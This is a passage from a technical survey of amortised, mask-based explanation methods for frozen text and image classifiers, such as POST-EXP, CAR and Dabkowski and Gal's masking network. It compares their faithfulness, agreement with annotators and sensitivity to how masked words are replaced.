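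They also ran Fong and Vedaldi's method on 500 ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet-101. Keeping only the top pixels lowered the probability by 0.260 with that method and 0.196 with MaRC. Removing those pixels lowered it by about 0.61 with either method.

The choice of target mattered here too. For the image classifier ViT-B/16, optimising the class probability gave a mask of only an animal's head and tail, which distinguish it from other classes. A target based mostly on the class's own logit gave a mask of everything that indicated the class. That target can still have the problem of the three extra points for every "the".

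The main drawback is time, because MaRC needs hundreds of classifier runs and gradient computations per input. This takes about one minute for an image and two to three minutes for a text with BERT, so 1,000 text reviews would take between 33 and 50 hours.

### What one network for all inputs gains and loses

Amortisation moves this work to a single training run. Explaining a new review then takes only one forward pass through the generator, without running the classifier or computing gradients.

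A generator also treats inputs consistently. A fresh optimisation for each review may settle on "wonderful" in one and "superb" in the next, depending on the starting point. A trained generator always gives the same mask for the same text and has to apply what it has learned to every text. Dabkowski and Gal argue that this makes it harder, though not impossible, to produce adversarial masks, which change the classifier's output through artefacts instead of evidence.

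The price is a gap to the best mask for each input. If $J(x,m)$ is the objective for text $x$ and mask $m$, the average gap is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_m J(x,m) - J\big(x, g_{\theta}(x)\big)\Big]$$

This can't be negative, because the generator's mask is one of the masks that the maximum considers.

For example, suppose "cheap" adds 0.8 to the positive logit in "food wonderful and cheap" but subtracts 1.5 in "the chairs looked cheap", and each kept word carries a penalty of 0.3. Optimising separately for each text would keep "cheap" in the first, for a net gain of 0.5, and drop it in the second. A generator too simple to distinguish the two uses must either keep both, for a net loss of 1.3, or drop both. It therefore drops both, and the first rationale omits a word that supported the positive label.

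A bidirectional LSTM can use context, but only as far as its size and training allow. Part of the gap between the generator and a separate search on each input comes from this limited capacity and appears even on the training texts. Another part appears on new texts that differ from those in training. If the classifier has learned to associate "Friday" with complaints but the word occurs in only two training reviews, the generator has had little chance to learn this. A search on a new review that mentions Friday would test the word directly.

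A per-input search may also stop at a local optimum and miss the best mask. A trained generator can therefore produce a mask that scores better on the objective than the one the search finds, though never better than the true optimum.

### Dabkowski and Gal's masking network

Dabkowski and Gal trained a generator for image classifiers two years before POST-EXP. They wanted a mask to do well at both of Fong and Vedaldi's games, so their loss has four terms:

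$$\lambda_1\,\text{TV}(m) + \lambda_2\,\text{AV}(m) - \log p_c(\Phi(x,m)) + \lambda_3\, p_c(\Phi(x,1-m))^{\lambda_4}$$

- $\text{TV}(m)$ is the total variation, here the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values. It keeps the mask smooth.
- $\text{AV}(m)$ is the average mask value and keeps the region small.
- The log-probability term rewards preservation, meaning that the classifier still recognises the class from the kept region.
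- The last term rewards deletion, meaning that the classifier no longer recognises the class from what remains.

They set $\lambda_1 = 10$, $\lambda_2 = 0.001$, $\lambda_3 = 5$ and $\lambda_4 = 0.3$. Because the exponent $\lambda_4$ is small, the loss still rewards further deletion when the probability is already low. When the probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the last term falls by 0.94, compared with 0.05 if the exponent were 1.

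During training, removed pixels are replaced at random, half the time with a heavily blurred copy of the image and otherwise with a random colour plus noise. This stops the generator from relying on one kind of replacement. For instance, if the gaps were always filled with green, they could resemble grass and so raise the classifier's probability of "giraffe".

The generator is a U-Net, a network that first shrinks an image to a coarse grid of features and then builds it back up, reusing the finer features from the way down. The shrinking half is a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, whose weights stay fixed. Each class $s$ has an embedding, a learned vector $C_s$. At each location of the coarsest grid, the network multiplies the feature vector $X_{ij}$ by a gate:

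$$Y_{ij} = X_{ij}\,\sigma(X_{ij}^\top C_s)$$

The gate is close to 1 where the features match the class and close to 0 elsewhere. It roughly locates the object, and the later layers sharpen the outline. The network produces over 100 masks per second on a standard graphics card.

Dabkowski and Gal trained one such generator for each of three classifiers (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50) on 250,000 ImageNet images. One pass through these images takes about as many classifier runs as optimising 2,500 images separately at 100 steps each, so training a generator takes less computation overall after a fairly small number of inputs.

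When the generator was always given the true label during training, it learned to ignore the label and mask the dominant object in every image. Most ImageNet photographs show one large object, which is also the labelled one, so masking that object achieves a low loss without using the class embedding.

To solve this, they supplied a false label 30% of the time and, in those cases, applied only the area penalty. The generator can then reduce its loss only by returning an empty mask, so it has to detect whether the image contains the named class. After this change, it returned no mask for "Irish setter" when the image had no such dog, and it left out a cat when the class was "desk".

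This works with 1,000 classes because a false class is usually absent from the picture. It would work poorly for the restaurant review because, with only two classes, the false label is always the class the classifier did not choose. The generator would therefore learn to return an empty rationale for the negative class even when the review contains a complaint. POST-EXP avoids this problem by training a separate generator for each class, so no generator needs the class as an input, which it could learn to ignore. Training 1,000 generators would take a lot of computation.

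To test how well the masks localise objects, Dabkowski and Gal gave the generator the true label and drew the tightest box around all pixels with a mask value above 0.5. A box counted as correct if its overlap with a human-drawn box was more than half of the area the two covered together. The error was 39.8% for the generator trained on AlexNet, 36.9% for GoogLeNet and 36.7% for ResNet-50. A network trained with human-drawn boxes had an error of 34.3%.

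They compared other methods only on GoogLeNet. They also cropped the image to each box and computed the log of the crop's share of the image area minus the log of the class probability the classifier gave the crop. A low value means that a small crop is enough for the classifier to recognise the class.

| Method, explaining GoogLeNet | Localisation error | Crop score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 57.8% | – |
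| Class activation mapping | 48.1% | – |
| Fixed box in the centre | 46.3% | 0.645 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask optimisation | 43.1% | – |
| Guided backpropagation | 42.0% | – |
| Gradient | 41.7% | 0.451 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 39.0% | 0.415 |
| Feedback (per-image optimisation of activations) | 38.7% | – |
| Trained generator | 36.9% | 0.318 |
| Human-drawn boxes | 0% | 0.284 |

The generator did better than both methods that optimise separately for each image, but this doesn't show that the amortisation gap is small, because the methods had different objectives. Fong and Vedaldi's method, for example, had no preservation term. Measuring the gap would require comparing the generator's loss on an image with the loss that a separate optimisation reaches on that image under the same objective. Dabkowski and Gal don't report this comparison.

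Localisation is also a weak test of an explanation. Dabkowski and Gal describe a classifier that recognises polar bears by the snow around them. A faithful map for that classifier would highlight the snow and fail the test. The gradient baseline uses the size of the gradient without its sign, so the table doesn't test signed gradient × input.

The ResNet-50 inside the generator adds to the doubt because it was already good at finding objects before the generator's training began. A mask that fits the object well may therefore owe more to ResNet-50 than to the classifier under study. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the generator may have biases. They also trained a generator from scratch on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, and still got masks that looked sensible. This shows that the method doesn't need a pretrained network, but not how much ResNet-50 influenced the ImageNet masks.

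### Which components matter

Phang and colleagues tested components of masking methods one at a time on ImageNet, keeping the choice with the lowest localisation error at each stage. Their results therefore share the weakness of that measure.

Combining preservation and deletion worked better than either alone. For deletion, maximising the classifier's uncertainty about the removed part worked better than minimising the probability of the true class. With a fixed classifier, deletion objectives alone did very badly, but a preservation objective alone was competitive, which is moderately encouraging for the POST-EXP approach.

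The generator takes the classifier's internal activations as input, and activations from the last two of five groups of layers were enough. Generators given only the earliest layers tended to do poorly. Localisation did not improve much with more elaborate additions, such as networks that fill removed regions with realistic content, or binary masks trained with Gumbel sampling.

Training the classifier alongside the generator reduced the localisation error further, but this is not possible when the classifier is frozen. The classifier keeps learning to classify masked images, and the generator has to work against a pool of the classifier's past versions. Phang and colleagues stress that the resulting map shows what any classifier of this kind could use, and may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one.

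They also found that a generator needs little data. With 10 images from each of the 1,000 classes, the localisation error was 38.5%. That was only 0.7 percentage points worse than using all the images for the same number of training steps, and 2.7 points worse than full training. The variety of classes mattered more than the number of images, since 12,500 images from only 100 classes gave a worse result than these 10,000. These figures are for the version with the continually trained classifier.

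Such a small training set suggests that the generator mostly learns to read out information already in the classifier's late layers. Phang and colleagues tested whether the masks depend on the classifier by replacing its weights with random ones, layer by layer, and the masks became less similar to the originals. This is weaker evidence than it would be for POST-EXP, because randomising the weights also scrambles the activations that their generator receives as input.

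### POST-EXP trained on its own test inputs

POST-EXP falls between the two approaches. It uses one generator for many reviews, but that generator was trained on the same reviews it had to explain. Chang and colleagues defend this by analogy with gradient-based methods, which need no supervision either.

The defence is valid for leakage, because the generators had no labels or annotations to copy. But the procedure removes the part of the amortisation gap that comes from new texts, which would affect a generator in normal use, and leaves only the part due to limited capacity.

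It also leaves the generator with few texts to learn from. For books, the evaluation used 100 annotated reviews, while the adversarial method trained on 20,000 separate ones. About 15 passes through 100 reviews make 1,500 text presentations, or 15 per text, while MaRC uses hundreds of steps per text.

This makes the comparison with the adversarial method hard to interpret, because the two differences work in opposite directions. Training on the test reviews should help POST-EXP reach a higher logit on them, so a win might not hold for reviews it hasn't seen. But having so few reviews may have left it poorly trained, which could partly explain a loss. The size of the advantage from training on the test reviews is also unclear, because a higher logit need not bring a rationale closer to the human annotations.

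A fairer experiment would train POST-EXP on the separate training set, test it on unseen reviews, and then continue training on the test reviews. Any rise in the objective during the last stage would show how far the generator had fallen short on new inputs. This would also help the engineer decide whether to use the generator's mask as it is or refine it with a few optimisation steps on each new review.

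### Amortised explanations of language models

Recent work on frozen language models also uses amortisation, but usually to predict how much each part of the input matters rather than to raise a class logit.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, study which parts of a prompt led a language model to write a given sentence. The direct approach, similar to LIME, fits a linear model to the effects of removing random parts of the prompt, which takes at least 32 runs of the language model for every new example. Their method, AT2, instead learns one coefficient for each attention head, a unit through which the model draws on earlier tokens. It scores a token by summing the attention the token receives from each head, weighted by these coefficients.

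Training AT2 took 64,000 runs of the language model, with 32 random removals for each of 2,000 examples. The direct approach needs as many runs to handle 2,000 new examples, so AT2 saves work after that. For each new example, AT2 takes less than half the time of a single forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass, as measured on Llama-3.1-8B.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2 on three language models, using 400 examples from each of several datasets. They measured how far the probability of the sentence fell when they removed the five highest-scoring parts, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 did about as well as the direct approach with many removals, and better than both average attention and the size of the gradient. It worked about equally well whether its training examples came from the task being tested or from a general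 dataset.

This comes closer to measuring an amortisation gap than the image experiments, because the separate fit for each example has the same goal as the trained version. The small gap is encouraging, but AT2's task is easier than a rationale generator's. AT2 doesn't have to find the best selection, and it can use the frozen model's attention weights, whereas POST-EXP's generators receive only the text.

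*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) takes amortisation further by learning one mask for a whole task. Its masks cover a language model's internal components, such as attention heads, instead of the words in its input. A single mask makes sense here because an attention head can play a similar role in every input, whereas the role of the twelfth word varies from review to review.

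At each training step, the method picks a random number of components to keep and replaces the outputs of the others with those from a contrasting input. It needs no sparsity penalty, and a single training run produces a ranking that works for any number of kept components. Other mask-learning methods need a separate run for each number, which took about 50 times as much compute in the paper's comparison. Arora and colleagues also prove a link to saliency. The first gradient of the scores equals gradient × input at the masked input, apart from a constant shift. After one step of plain gradient descent, the scores equal, on average, a form of integrated gradients with the same kind of shift.

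Arora and colleagues' method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers when only the kept components are active, as a ratio to the same gap in the full model. A score near 1 would mean that the kept components reproduce the full model's behaviour, so 5.6 means that they exaggerate it considerably. Arora and colleagues recognise this flaw and add a measure based only on whether the right answer still has the higher logit, on which their method also does well. Any generator trained to raise a logit as far as possible may exaggerate the model's behaviour in the same way.

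Other researchers train a network to imitate a slow explanation method. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) computes Shapley values for a set of training texts and trains a model to predict them for new texts without running the classifier again. *GRAIL* (2026) does something similar for time series and reports average speed-ups of 33 to 257 times. Its network failed completely, outputting only the average of its targets, until it received each point's position as an extra input. As with Dabkowski and Gal's ignored class label, the problem was in the explainer's setup, not the classifier.

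## Rationales for each class, and the 2019 test against human annotations

POST-EXP has one generator per class, so it returns a rationale for the negative label even when the classifier labels a review positive with near certainty. This rationale is the strongest evidence for the negative label that the generator can select from the words in the review, given the penalties on length and fragmentation. It can't be the reason for the classifier's decision, because the classifier chose the positive label.

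The engineer can't tell how strong that case is from the highlighted words alone. "Waiter ignored us" might by itself give the negative label log-odds of 2, while the best fragment for that label in a review full of praise might give only −3. The engineer should look at the fragment's score as well as its words.

It also matters whether the words counted against the decision in the full review. "Waiter ignored us" probably did, so deleting it should make the classifier more confident in the positive label. But when "bad" comes from "not bad", deleting it from the full text makes the positive label less likely, so it did not count against the decision.

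Chang and colleagues call a rationale factual if it supports the review's correct label and counterfactual if it supports another label. When the classifier gets a review wrong, the factual rationale therefore supports the correct label rather than the one the classifier predicted.

"Counterfactual" often has a different meaning in later work. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for an edited text with a different label. Its method masks the words most relevant to the current label, and a language model fills the gaps to suit the other label, so "the waiter ignored us" might become "the waiter looked after us". When half the words of film reviews were masked, a separate classifier gave 93% of the edited reviews the intended label, about the same share as for reviews edited by people. Such an edit shows one way to change the label, whereas a counterfactual rationale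 can only use words already in the text.

### Class-wise Adversarial Rationalization

The method that Chang and colleagues proposed, Class-wise Adversarial Rationalization (CAR), has no frozen classifier. For each class, it trains three networks against one another. For the positive class, they are:

- a factual generator, which selects words from positive reviews;
- a counterfactual generator, which selects words from negative reviews;
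- a discriminator, which receives only the selected words and estimates the probability that they came from a positive review.

Write $z^f$ and $z^c$ for the rationales from the factual and counterfactual generators, $Y$ for the true label and $t$ for the class. Training looks for the discriminator $d_t$ that maximises

$$P(Y=t)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log d_t(z^f)\,\big|\,Y=t\big] + P(Y\neq t)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-d_t(z^c))\,\big|\,Y\neq t\big]$$

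Both generators are trained to raise the discriminator's estimate, subject to the length and continuity penalties. The factual generator's objective therefore agrees with the discriminator's, while the counterfactual generator's opposes it.

In practice, CAR uses one network per class as both generators, with the true label as an extra input that switches between them. The label isn't available for new reviews, so CAR always uses the factual setting for them.

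A theorem in the paper describes which words the generators should choose. It treats a review as a bag of words, so only the presence of each word matters, not the order. It also assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class and that the generators select each word independently.

Suppose "waiter" occurs in 20% of both positive and negative reviews, while "wonderful" occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. If the factual generator selects every "waiter", the counterfactual generator can do the same, and the word doesn't help the discriminator tell their rationales apart. If the factual generator selects every "wonderful", the counterfactual generator can match it in only 10% of negative reviews. If it does so and the classes are the same size, a rationale containing "wonderful" comes from a positive review with probability $0.3/(0.3+0.1) = 75\%$.

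Let $p_i$ be the rate at which the factual generator selects word $i$, and $Q_i$ the share of texts from the other class that contain the word. The counterfactual generator's best selection rate is $\min(p_i, Q_i)$. The factual generator does best by selecting, from the words that are more common in its own class, the set that most clearly separates the class from the average text. The same reasoning suggests that a code of commas and full stops shared with the discriminator would not help the factual generator, because the counterfactual generator could copy it.

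The independence assumption rules out interactions such as "not bad". CAR's networks are bidirectional LSTMs, which can use word order, but the theorem doesn't cover what they learn from it. The theorem also covers only two classes.

A more important limitation for the engineer is that the word frequencies in the theorem come from the reviews and their labels. CAR finds words that distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, regardless of how any particular classifier uses them. Chang and colleagues suggest explaining an existing classifier by replacing the labels with its predictions. But if the reviews it classifies as positive happen to mention dessert more often, CAR could select "dessert" even though the word has no effect on the classifier's predictions.

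### Agreement with the annotators

The 2019 study compared CAR and POST-EXP with the jointly trained model of Lei and colleagues, which it calls RNP. All the generators had the same architecture, as did the networks that classified or discriminated. There were eight tasks with two classes each:

- **Amazon reviews** of books and electronics. The study used reviews that list "pros:" and "cons:" and took up to 100 tokens after each marker as the correct rationale for the positive or negative label.
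- **Beer reviews** with separate ratings for appearance, aroma and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). Annotators had marked which aspects each sentence was about.
- **Hotel reviews** with separate ratings for location, service and cleanliness. Annotators had marked the text that explained each rating.

For the beer and hotel reviews, each aspect had its own classifier, trained on full reviews to predict that aspect's rating. The target rationale length was about 20% of the words for Amazon and 10% for the others.

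Precision is the share of selected words that are in the annotation, and recall is the share of annotated words that the method selects. F1 is their harmonic mean. The table gives F1 in percent for factual rationales.

| Task | RNP | POST-EXP | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 29.5 | 39.8 | 43.6 |
| Amazon electronics | 31.3 | 38.8 | 46.4 |
| Beer appearance | 56.2 | 50.4 | 59.9 |
| Beer aroma | 57.3 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
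| Beer palate | 47.5 | 29.4 | 50.9 |
| Hotel location | 48.6 | 31.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel service | 39.1 | 30.3 | 41.1 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 33.0 | 23.3 | 33.9 |

POST-EXP did better than RNP on both Amazon tasks, where only the sentiment matters. It did 6 to 18 points worse on all six tasks that also require the right aspect.

POST-EXP still selected words much better than chance. The reported scores imply that marked palate sentences make up about 12% of the words in a beer review, so words chosen at random would have about that precision. POST-EXP's precision was 33%, compared with 53% for RNP and 57% for CAR.

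CAR matched the human annotations best on every aspect except aroma. Chang and colleagues suggest that the aroma sentences that annotators marked often mix praise and criticism, so a rationale for one label covers only part of them. POST-EXP has the same disadvantage, since it also selects evidence for one label at a time.

Small differences in the table mean little, because the annotated set for books had only 100 reviews and the study reports each method's best test score among the settings that gave roughly the target length. The beer results are almost entirely about praise, since the annotated palate reviews include 785 positive and only 20 negative reviews. RNP's scores are not comparable with the 80% to 96% precision that Lei and colleagues reported, because the 2019 study reduced the ratings to two classes, which makes the task harder.

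Only the Amazon reviews have annotations for counterfactual rationales. On the book reviews, POST-EXP had an F1 of 47.4 and CAR had 31.5, but POST-EXP also selected more of the words (27.9%, compared with 15.2% for CAR). The annotated text makes up a little over half of these reviews, so even a perfect selection could reach an F1 of only about 68 at POST-EXP's length and 44 at CAR's. Both methods reached about 70% of their maximum, and their precision was similar (70.2% for POST-EXP and 72.2% for CAR), so POST-EXP's lead comes almost entirely from selecting more text.

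### What readers could guess

The study also tested the rationales on people, using 100 reviews per task. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw only the selected words, with a block in place of each unselected word. They guessed the sentiment and, for beer and hotels, also which of the three aspects the rationale was about. A counterfactual rationale succeeded if it led the reader to guess the opposite of the true sentiment.

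For factual rationales from Amazon book reviews, readers guessed the sentiment correctly 81% of the time with RNP, 84% with POST-EXP and 91% with CAR. Counterfactual rationales misled them 59% of the time with POST-EXP and 68% with CAR.

The beer and hotel results are more informative because the study reports sentiment and aspect separately. The table gives the share of correct guesses for factual rationales. Random guessing would give 0.50 for sentiment and 0.33 for aspect.

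| Task | Sentiment: RNP | POST-EXP | CAR | Aspect: RNP | POST-EXP | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Beer aroma | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Beer palate | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Hotel location | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Hotel service | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
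| Hotel cleanliness | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

Readers recognised the sentiment more often with POST-EXP than with RNP in five of the six tasks, but they never recognised the aspect more often with POST-EXP. With 100 reviews, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but the gap between 0.48 and 0.75 on the palate aspect is too large for that.

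Both methods did worse on counterfactual rationales. For palate, readers chose the opposite sentiment and the right aspect 25% of the time with POST-EXP and 43% with CAR. (The paper's bar chart shows 49% and 51%, but these appear to be the scores for aspect alone.) For cleanliness, the figures were 6% and 8%. Chang and colleagues explain that comments on cleanliness tend to be short and one-sided, so they contain little text that supports the opposite label, and CAR often selected phrases about other aspects instead.

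### Two explanations for the weak aspect scores

That can't be the main reason for POST-EXP's low aspect scores on factual rationales, because RNP and CAR usually found text about the right aspect in the same kind of review. The generator may explain the classifier badly. Alternatively, its rationales may accurately reflect a classifier that was trained on full reviews to predict the palate rating and relies partly on words about taste, smell or the beer in general.

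The data make the second explanation plausible. *Comparing Without Saying* (2026) finds that people's opinions of a beer's palate and taste depend strongly on each other, and that reviewers use words such as "balanced" and "refreshing" for both. The vocabulary for appearance is more distinct, and this is the beer aspect on which POST-EXP agreed best with the annotators. However, the 2019 study used beer reviews that Lei and colleagues had selected to reduce the correlation between ratings, which should weaken the effect.

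Even jointly trained models select general remarks. In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), RNP models trained on aroma or palate selected the reviewer's overall verdict in more than 20% of reviews during the first seven passes through the data.

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence, also using the decorrelated beer reviews. The researchers trained an LSTM to predict the aroma rating from full reviews, froze it, and then gave it only the sentences that annotators had marked as about aroma. They replaced every other word's vector with the average over the vocabulary. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted rating for one review barely changed from 0.900, while the rating for another fell from 0.928 to 0.624. The change varied widely across the annotated reviews, and Carter and colleagues conclude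 that the network often relied on text that people don't consider relevant. Some of the fall may have occurred because a mostly blank review is unlike the reviews the network was trained on.

They also searched for the smallest sets of words that kept the predicted rating above 0.85. The search repeatedly removes the word whose removal lowers the score least, then restores words in reverse order until the score is high enough. These sets usually contained about 4% of the text. They fell inside the marked sentences more often in reviews where those sentences were enough for the classifier, with a correlation of 0.49. This is the expected pattern if the highlights reflect the classifier, since they should match the annotators' marks only where the classifier relies on the same text.

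A convolutional network predicted aroma almost as accurately as the LSTM, but the words that sufficed for its predictions were often general praise, such as "delicious" or "very nice". Even perfectly faithful explanations of two similarly accurate classifiers can therefore get very different scores for agreement with annotators.

These results make it likely that truthful reporting accounts for some of POST-EXP's low aspect scores, but they don't rule out bad explanations. Suppose a palate classifier has learned to ignore praise for the smell, so that "wonderful" adds 2 to the positive logit, but nothing if "smell" is also present. For "the smell is wonderful", the generator can drop "smell" and keep "wonderful", which raises the logit by 2. Readers will then guess the right sentiment but not the aspect, and "wonderful" lies outside the marked palate sentences. The scores would be the same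 if the classifier had actually relied on "wonderful".

Deleting words from the full review can distinguish these cases, which agreement with annotators can't. Suppose the log-odds of the positive palate label are 3.0. If deleting the marked palate sentence lowers them to 0.5, while deleting the generator's words lowers them only to 2.9, the generator has explained the decision badly. If the results are reversed, the generator is right about the classifier. If neither deletion has much effect, the evidence may be redundant, which the engineer can test by deleting both together.

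To test whether poor training is to blame, the engineer can also compute the training objective for the generator's mask and for an equally long selection of words from the marked sentences. If the marked words score higher, training failed to find a mask that was better under its own objective. This could easily happen, because POST-EXP was trained on so few reviews.

Researchers can also modify a dataset so that they know in advance which features a model must be using. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) takes this approach, and in its tests, rationale models tended to select additional features unrelated to the label. For the beer reviews, one could insert an invented word that determines the palate label, train a classifier on the modified reviews, and check whether the generator selects that word.

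Changing the training data can also show how much the aspect scores depend on what a model has learned. In *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (2022), jointly trained models reached an average F1 of 42.0 on palate, with a spread of 26.9. Adding counterfactual examples to the training data raised the average to 61.6 and cut the spread to 2.8. An equivalent test for POST-EXP would be to retrain the classifier on such data, freeze it, and train new generators.

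A saliency map of the same frozen classifier would also have been a useful comparison. If gradient × input had also given high scores to words outside the palate sentences, an undertrained generator would be a less likely explanation. Chang and colleagues say they will evaluate gradient-based methods, but their experiments don't include a saliency map.

### Later class-wise methods

*Distribution Matching for Rationalization* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) added two requirements to CAR. The network that classifies the rationales should have similar internal features for the rationale and the full text, and its output for the rationale should match that of a classifier trained on full texts. The F1 score for aroma, where CAR had been weak, rose from 40.1 to 54.3, and scores for the other five beer and hotel aspects rose by 0.8 to 4.8 points.

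Huang and colleagues took CAR's scores from the 2019 study instead of rerunning CAR. They list 31.2 for hotel cleanliness, but the figure in the 2019 paper is 33.9. The lower figure would put CAR behind RNP, which scored 33.0 on that aspect.

Brinner and Zarrieß reran CAR in their own version built on BERT. They used film reviews and invasion biology abstracts, where each abstract can address several of ten hypotheses. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures agreement with annotators across all rationale lengths and has a maximum of 1.

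| Method | Biology abstracts | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.220 | 0.316 |
| RNP | 0.272 | 0.516 |
| CAR | 0.314 | 0.384 |
| MaRC | 0.366 | 0.428 |
| Network trained on MaRC's masks | 0.431 | 0.565 |
| Brinner and Zarrieß's joint model | 0.445 | 0.567 |

CAR did better than RNP on the abstracts, where a separate rationale for each class is useful, but much worse on the film reviews, so its 2019 lead doesn't hold on every dataset. The new version shares more weights between classes than the original, which may have affected the result.

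The joint model produces a mask for every class, but during training only the masks for a text's true labels have to preserve the classification. The other masks receive only the regularising penalties, which favour selecting little text. A model trained on restaurant reviews might still highlight "waiter ignored us" in a positive review as evidence for the negative label, because it has learned from negative reviews what complaints look like. But its training doesn't reward it for finding the strongest complaint there, whereas the training of POST-EXP and CAR does.

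Neither study tested POST-EXP. The nearest equivalent is the network trained on MaRC's masks, which is also a generator for a frozen classifier but is trained to imitate optimised masks instead of to raise a logit. Its output matched the human annotations better than the optimised masks did, and on film reviews it also scored better in tests that keep or remove the top-ranked words. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute this to training on many texts, since the accidental features of one text's mask rarely recur in others. A post-hoc generator can thus agree well with annotators, although they used annotated validation texts to decide which version of each trained model to keep, an advantage that POST-EXP lacked.

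## Masks that raise the logit without showing evidence

The POST-EXP objective rewards any mask that gives the masked text a high logit at a low penalty. It has no term for evidence, so a generator can find masks that score well but have little to do with why the classifier labelled the full review as it did.

### Text with holes

The restaurant classifier learned from complete reviews. When the mask keeps three of the 19 tokens, the classifier receives vectors of zeros in place of the other 16, and its training did not determine the logit for such an input.

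Consider again the short review "Service slow but food wonderful and cheap", with a penalty of 0.3 per token and no continuity penalty. Suppose each blank raises the positive logit by 0.6 and lowers the negative logit by 0.6, while every word's contribution stays the same. Keeping a token now means giving up a blank. For the positive class, this raises the effective penalty per token from 0.3 to 0.9, so the best rationale shrinks from "wonderful" and "cheap" to "wonderful" alone. For the negative class, the effective penalty falls to −0.3, so the best rationale grows from "slow" to six tokens: "service slow but food", "and" and the full stop.

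Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built an extreme case in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They put a detector in front of an ordinary film-review classifier and trained the detector to distinguish full reviews, highlights, and the text left after removing a highlight. Full reviews go to the classifier. For a highlight, the system gives the predicted label a probability of 1, and for leftover text, a probability of 0.

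The predictions and highlights for full reviews stayed the same. But comprehensiveness (how far the predicted label's probability falls without the highlighted words) rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based highlights and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words. The detectors identified the type of input correctly 85% to 94% of the time on film reviews, so masked text is easy to recognise.

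Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a classifier, but the experiment shows that two classifiers can agree on every full text and still respond very differently to masked texts. A post-hoc generator learns only from the masked texts.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that a classifier has learned nothing from data about masked inputs in an unfamiliar format. Its output on them therefore depends largely on its random starting weights and its designer's settings, while people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned. Earlier researchers had a different concern, that a drop in accuracy on masked inputs could come from either the missing information or the unfamiliar format. Hase and colleagues reply that there is no ambiguity for one trained classifier,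 because replacing the words is what changed its output.

In their example, a classifier learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain its prediction for "awful", a typical method compares that prediction with the one for a special mask token. The training data never contained the mask token, so the prediction for it is close to arbitrary.

The engineer may reasonably want to understand how this particular classifier classifies full reviews, including any lasting effects of its random starting weights. But reviews full of blanks never reach the classifier in normal use, so its response to them isn't part of any decision she has to explain.

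### What to put in the holes

Zero vectors are only one way to remove a word. The table lists the main options for text and images, with the weakness of each.

| Replacement | What the classifier receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | A blank at the word's position | Usually absent from training |
| Mask token | A special token that BERT-like models saw in pretraining | Absent from the classification training |
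| Attention mask | The full text, with an instruction to ignore some positions | Works only in transformers |
| Deletion | A shorter text | Joins words that were not neighbours |
| Imputed words or pixels | Likely content from a second model | The new content can be evidence for a class |
| Blur | The image without fine detail | Broad shapes and colours remain |
| Plain colour or noise | A patch unrelated to the image | The patch can resemble something, as green resembles grass |

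To compare the five text options, Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and SST-2 (sentences from film reviews). They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Because every option removed the same tokens, they treated differences in accuracy as differences in how unfamiliar the resulting input was to the classifier.

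The mask token and the attention mask did best. With BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zero vectors than with the mask token. POST-EXP could have the same problem, although its classifier is a recurrent network and may react differently.

Hase and colleagues also tried imputation, in which a language model fills the gaps and the classifier's predictions are averaged over the fillings. It did surprisingly badly, often scoring more than 10 points below the best option. This may be because the fillings changed the meaning of the text, not because the text was unfamiliar to the classifier. If the gap in "the food was ___" comes from a complaint and the language model suggests "good", the classifier can classify the new sentence correctly and still get the original label wrong.

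A more thorough remedy is to train the classifier on masked texts as well. Hase and colleagues call their version counterfactual training. Every batch contains each text twice, once in full and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. With BERT on SNLI, this raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and almost removed the differences between replacements. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

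This produces a new classifier. If the old one is already in use, explaining the new one doesn't help the engineer, because the two may rely on different words. Hase and colleagues also don't claim that random starting weights stop mattering altogether.

Without retraining, she can set a hard budget that fixes the number of blanks, so a constant bonus per blank no longer affects which words are best. She can also compare the rationale's logit with the average logit of random masks that keep the same number of words. If "food was wonderful" scores 4.0 and random three-word masks average 3.5, most of the score comes from the blanks.

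### Patterns tuned to the classifier

Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it even though people see no difference. A mask can make such changes too, especially if its values can be fractions.

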